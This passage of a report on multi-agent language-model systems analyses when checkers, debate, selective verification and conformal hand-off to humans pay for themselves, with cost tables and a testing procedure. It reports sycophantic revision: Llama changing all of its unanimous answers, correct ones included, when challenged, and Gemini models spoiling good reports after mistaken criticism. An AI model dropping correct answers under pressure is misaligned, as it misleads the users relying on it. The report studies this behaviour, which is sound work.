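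Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that under a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too little room to reason. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a best team size of about eight for building web applications. The two results are compatible, because the second study's best size is the one at which each agent used the fewest tokens, and that size doesn't necessarily produce the best software.

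### When one agent is already good

Kim, Gu and colleagues also estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. A strong agent leaves fewer errors to correct, but the team's messages still take as much computation. In the two later sets of tests, this threshold correctly predicted the outcome for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task type.

The 45 per cent threshold is much less certain than the general idea. Each of those later tests used only 20 tasks, so a typical success rate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The statistical effect behind the threshold was significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004), but not after the researchers allowed for results on the same test being related. The single agent's score remained a significant predictor of a team's score, but that may only mean that tasks easy for one agent are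 also easy for several.

The averages in the table don't follow the threshold closely either. On office tasks, the single agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time and a debating team 66 per cent. On command-line work, the single agent succeeded only 34 per cent of the time, and adding a coordinator made the result worse. Whether the task divides into separate parts seems to matter at least as much as how good the single agent is.

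## When is a checker worth its cost?

A developer pays for a checker on every task, but it can only save money on the tasks that the proposer got wrong. Let $p$ be the share of tasks the proposer gets right, $m$ the checker's miss rate and $f$ its false alarm rate. If an undetected error costs $E$, a false alarm costs $F$ and one check costs $K$, the average gain per task is

$$(1-p)(1-m)\,E \;-\; p\,f\,F \;-\; K$$

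The table uses a miss rate of 0.3, a false alarm rate of 0.1, and costs of $20 per error and $5 per false alarm. The check costs $0.52, the average price of a bug-finding review in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment.

| Proposer right | Saved by catching errors | Lost to false alarms | Price of the check | Gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $5.60 | $0.30 | $0.52 | $4.78 |
| 90% | $1.40 | $0.45 | $0.52 | $0.43 |
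| 98% | $0.28 | $0.49 | $0.52 | −$0.73 |

At these prices, the checker stops paying for itself once the proposer's accuracy reaches about 93 per cent. The cost of an error matters just as much as accuracy. At $100 per error, checking the proposer that is right 98 per cent of the time would gain $0.39 per task.

The rule counts every error the checker catches as avoided, but the proposer may fail to repair the defect or may introduce another. If the team avoids only half of the caught errors, the gain in the first row falls to $1.98, and the break-even point falls to about 86 per cent. The rule also gives every error the same cost, so it overstates the value of a checker that finds cheap mistakes and misses expensive ones.

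### Delay and reading time

Checking delays every task, so the cost of the delay is part of the price of the check. If a check takes two minutes and each minute of waiting costs $0.25, the break-even point in the example drops from 93 to about 90 per cent. For work that can wait overnight, the delay may cost nothing.

People's time is often the larger expense. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) compares the time and money needed to assess warnings from programs that scan code for bugs without running it. A person needed about 20 minutes per warning, over several rounds of review, while a language model needed between 2 and 110 seconds and cost at most $0.12.

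Suppose someone who earns $60 an hour spends 20 minutes on each of the checker's objections. In 100 tasks from the proposer that is right 60 per cent of the time, the checker raises 28 correct objections and 6 false ones. Reading all 34 objections costs $680, which is more than the $560 that the errors they reveal would have cost. At five minutes per objection, reading them costs $170, so the check is worthwhile again.

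The false alarm rate largely determines whether people can use a checker. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured this rate for models that look for invented references in research papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, both since superseded, caught 92 and 91 per cent of the faulty references, but Sonnet wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the valid ones and DeepSeek flagged 70 per cent. In a batch of 1,000 references with 20 faulty ones, each model would find about 18, but a person would also have to check about 158 valid references flagged by Sonnet, or 688 flagged by DeepSeek.

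A more thorough check can raise more false alarms. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 search publication databases, it caught 97 per cent of the faulty references instead of 84 per cent, but its false alarm rate rose from 41 to 48 per cent. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match.

A stronger check is worth choosing over a cheaper one if its extra price is no more than the extra loss it prevents, a rule that *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives for a chain of agents. Kaddour and colleagues' bug-finding review cost $0.29 more than their ordinary one. If an error costs $20 and both reviews have the same false alarm rate, the bug-finding review would have to catch about 4 percentage points more of the errors from a proposer that is right 60 per cent of the time to justify its price. For a proposer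 that is right 98 per cent of the time, the figure rises to 73 points, which is hardly possible.

The same model separates errors an agent inherits from errors it makes itself. Checking an agent's input can stop only inherited errors, so even a perfect check is of limited use if the agent makes most of the errors itself.

### Checking only some of the work

Selective checking uses a signal that takes little compute, such as disagreement among a few answers, to decide which tasks need more agents. The average compute per task is the compute for the signal, plus the compute for a full check multiplied by the share of tasks that get one.

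With the proposer that is right 98 per cent of the time, checking everything lost $0.73 per task. Suppose instead that a signal costing $0.02 per task selects 10 per cent of the tasks, and that these contain half of all the errors. If the checker works equally well on them, checking only those tasks gains about $0.02 per task overall. If the signal picked tasks at random, it would still lose about $0.09. Selective checking costs less than checking everything, but it is worth doing only if the signal finds tasks on which the checker can help.

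Kim and colleagues got their best results from a system that first looked up each reference by fixed rules and passed only the uncertain ones to a language model. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the system caught 99 per cent of the faulty references with a false alarm rate of 4 per cent. They treat this result as an upper limit because they developed the rule-based program alongside their test.

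Using a checker only when the vote is close can miss mistakes that all the agents share. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated the effect for nine imaginary agents that answer yes or no. Each agent is normally wrong 20 per cent of the time, but in a tenth of cases misleading evidence raises that to 80 or 90 per cent. A verifier that is wrong 2 per cent of the time can replace the majority's verdict in about a quarter of cases.

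| Share of verdicts that are wrong | Agents wrong 80% of the time on misleading evidence | Agents wrong 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| Check random cases | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Check the closest votes | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Check where the expected benefit is greatest | 7.9% | 6.7% |

In the right-hand column, the misleading evidence often leads a large majority to the wrong answer. Even unanimous verdicts are wrong 24 per cent of the time, so they are the best ones to check. A developer can learn this only by checking some unanimous verdicts as well as close ones.

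The calculation also assumes that evidence that misleads the agents doesn't mislead the verifier. When Krishnamaneni and Kurni had such evidence make the agents wrong 80 per cent of the time and the verifier wrong every time, checking everything produced slightly more errors than checking nothing (11.8 compared with 11.6 per cent).

### Where debate was safe and where it was useful

In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (May 2026) found a similar problem with real models. They tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, on 300 questions that each required several linked facts. They compared a single answer, a vote of three answers, and a debate between two agents and a moderator. Choosing the right method for each question would have scored about 14 points higher than using the best overall method for every question.

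The researchers then looked for a signal that could predict which questions needed a debate. The table groups Llama's results by how much the three votes agreed.

| Three votes | Questions | Debate corrected the vote | Debate spoiled the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

Debate rarely did harm when all three votes differed, partly because the vote was right on only 16 per cent of those questions, which left few correct answers to spoil. But 31 of the 47 questions on which debate helped were in the other two groups, including 17 on which the votes were unanimous. In those groups, debate spoiled slightly more answers than it corrected, and there was no way to tell from the votes whether it would help or harm on a given question.

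Debating only when all three votes differed raised accuracy over each model's best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 points for Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant. At the researchers' prices, though, voting first and debating a quarter of the questions would cost about a third less than debating them all.

Hu and colleagues also asked Llama to give one reason its answer might be wrong, and then to keep or change the answer. It changed all 127 of its unanimous answers, including the 66 that were right. The model may have been deferring to the challenge or following the format of the request, but either way its response didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

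### Debate guided by confidence

Confidence-guided debate uses the model's own token probabilities to decide when to consult other agents. In Yoa, Sim and colleagues' *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), a leader first answers alone, and the system examines the tokens in its final answer. If any token had a low probability, or if the probability was spread across many alternatives, the leader consults a critic and revises its answer. If the revised answer also fails this confidence test, the leader consults a supporter and then, if necessary, an expert. The process ends as soon as the leader's answer passes.

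On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the method did as well as voting at much lower cost. Both models in the table are now outdated.

| Accuracy and tokens per question | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 80.0%, 700 tokens | 73.0%, 1,000 tokens |
| Vote of seven | 86.4%, 5,200 tokens | 73.8%, 7,300 tokens |
| Ordinary debate | 74.8%, 11,800 tokens | 73.8%, 16,100 tokens |
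| Confidence-guided debate | 87.2%, 1,100 tokens | 74.2%, 1,800 tokens |

The saving is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. Confidence-guided debate answered only four more questions out of 500 correctly than the vote did with Gemini, and two more with GPT. Answers were right 85.5 per cent of the time when their least likely token had a probability of at least 99 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent when it was below 50 per cent. About one in seven of the most confident answers was therefore wrong, and a system that stops at high confidence wouldn't correct them. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

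Once a debate starts, adding more agents may not help. *HCP-MAD* (2026), also a staged design, reports that debates with more than two agents were about as accurate as debates with two but used many more tokens.

### When to answer and when to ask a person

Sometimes the best response to doubt is to ask a person, not another agent. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for making that decision. It produces a shortlist of possible answers, with a chosen chance of including the right one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, applied it to a debate on multiple-choice questions as follows:

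1. Each agent gives a probability for every option, and the system averages them.
2. The developer runs the team on $n$ questions with known answers. The score for each question is 1 minus the average probability of the right option, so a high score means that the team gave the right answer little chance.
3. The developer chooses an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$, such as 5 per cent, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 99 questions, this is the 95th score. Call it $q$.
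4. For a new question, the system keeps every option with an average probability of at least $1-q$.
5. If one option remains, the team answers. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none remains, a person reviews the whole question.

Suppose $q$ is 0.9, so an option needs a probability of at least 10 per cent to stay on the shortlist. If the agents' average probabilities for three options are 85, 9 and 6 per cent, only the first option stays and the team answers. If they are 70, 22 and 8 per cent, the first two stay and a person decides.

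The method works because the score of a new question's right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the scores from known questions of the same kind. With 99 known questions, it has 100 possible positions, so there is a 95 per cent chance that it falls in the first 95 and the answer is on the shortlist. This holds even if the agents are badly overconfident, though poor estimates usually make the shortlists longer.

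The guarantee is that, on average, at least 95 per cent of shortlists contain the right answer, but the team's own answers can be right less often than that. Suppose the team answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 15 right, while the other 80 go to a person with shortlists that all contain the right answer. The team's answers count as shortlists too, so 95 of the 100 contain the right answer and the guarantee holds, even though the team was right only 75 per cent of the time when it answered alone.

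The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to each subject or level of difficulty. It holds only if new questions resemble the known ones. It covers only a round of debate chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a team that stops at the first round in which only one option remains.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions from eight subjects, using Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each question took 12 model calls. After the debate, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 586 times and on the right one 3,434 times. The table compares conformal prediction with simpler rules for handing over these unanimous cases.

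| Rule for handing over | Wrong answers handed over | Right answers handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction, more than one option left | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Highest average probability below 95% | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Highest average probability below a fitted limit | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Probabilities spread too widely, with a fitted limit | 80.0% | 35.1% |

Conformal prediction sent 480 of the 586 unanimous wrong answers to a person for review, along with about 1,095 right ones, or more than two right answers for every wrong one. The fixed 95 per cent limit did nearly as well and sent fewer right answers for review. The fixed limit is probably the better starting point for a developer who doesn't need a guarantee or a shortlist.

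The results also varied widely by subject. When the team stopped at the first round with one option left, it answered 98.2 per cent of the mathematics questions but 6.2 per cent of the law questions. In mathematics, the method handed over only 11.4 per cent of the unanimous wrong answers after the final round. A developer therefore needs to test the rule on each kind of task that matters.

### One agent that rechecks its weakest claim

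A single agent can do some of a checker's work if it divides its answer into claims. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The model writes a full solution, then lists two to four claims that must all be true for the answer to be right, with its evidence and a probability for each. It rechecks the claim with the lowest probability and changes its answer only if it finds a definite error. Its final confidence is the product of the probabilities, so three claims at 80, 75 and 80 per cent give 48 per cent.

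This reduced overconfidence by 11 to 21 points across four Gemini models, including Google's newest, Gemini 4.0 Argon. Each model answered 500 questions. The last column gives the Brier score of an imaginary model whose stated confidence always equals the claim-by-claim method's true success rate.

| | Accuracy, ordinary → by claims | Brier score, ordinary → by claims | Brier score, constant estimate |
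|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 9.4% → 14.4% | 0.70 → 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 3.5 Flash | 30.8% → 35.0% | 0.58 → 0.49 | 0.23 |
| 3.8 Flash | 33.0% → 37.6% | 0.55 → 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 4.0 Argon | 45.6% → 46.6% | 0.44 → 0.34 | 0.25 |

The improvements in Brier score remained significant for all four models after Bui corrected for the number of comparisons, but the gain in accuracy remained significant only for Flash-Lite. Some of the drop in overconfidence comes from the arithmetic, because multiplying probabilities lowers them. The instructions also capped confidence at 80 per cent if any claim was unverified. The constant estimate still scores better in every row, so the models remained poor judges of their own answers.

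The method used between 5 and 151 per cent more tokens on short tasks. At the lower end, it adds far fewer tokens than a second agent would, but at the upper end it uses nearly as many as a vote of three.

The claim list stood out less in coding. On 30 tasks, Gemini 4.0 Argon passed 53 per cent without extra instructions, 70 per cent when it reviewed its own work before submitting, and 73 per cent with the claim list. On 64 command-line tasks, the claim list lowered its success rate from 45 to 33 per cent, though this could be due to chance. Bui did not compare the claim list with a separate checker, so it can serve as a baseline for a team of agents but is not a proven substitute for one.

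Writing the claims down early can also reduce the damage from false alarms. In another test, five Gemini models received mistaken criticism of 75 reports that were good enough to pass. They spoiled 55 per cent of the reports under ordinary instructions, 12 per cent when they listed their claims and evidence before reading the criticism, and 45 per cent when they made the list afterwards. When they made the list first, they still fixed 23 of 25 faulty reports after valid criticism, compared with 24 under ordinary instructions. The criticism came from simulated users, but a proposer could make the same kind of list before reading a checker's report.

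### A test for a team's own task

A developer can replace the invented figures in the break-even rule with measurements from a fairly small test:

1. Collect about 250 typical tasks with known outcomes. If the proposer is right 60 per cent of the time, they will include about 100 wrong answers and 150 right ones. A measured miss rate of 30 per cent then has a margin of error of about 9 points, and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent has one of about 5 points. If the proposer is right 98 per cent of the time, add wrong answers from past work, because 250 new tasks would contain only about five.
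2. Compare the team with one ordinary attempt, a vote among several attempts, and one agent that reviews its own work claim by claim. Give them all the same model, tools and requirements. If the checker uses a different model, also test that model alone.
3. Let the vote and the self-reviewing agent spend as much as the team, in money or in tokens both read and written. Include failed attempts and retries, as Krishnamaneni and Kurni recommend.
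4. Record accuracy, miss rate, false alarm rate, waiting time and the minutes people spend on objections. If the system states its confidence, record overconfidence, AUROC and the Brier score, and compare the Brier score with that of a constant estimate.
5. Choose the instructions, number of agents and any thresholds on one half of the tasks, then compare the designs on the other half. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in accuracy, the second half needs about 150 tasks if the two designs get different results on a fifth of them. A 5-point difference needs about 470 if they differ on 15 per cent.
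6. Put the results into the break-even rule, using the share of errors the team actually avoided, not the share the checker reported. Try both ends of each margin of error. If the gain changes sign, test more tasks before paying for the checker.

The developer should repeat the test after changing the model, because a better proposer leaves fewer errors to catch and a better checker may catch more of them.
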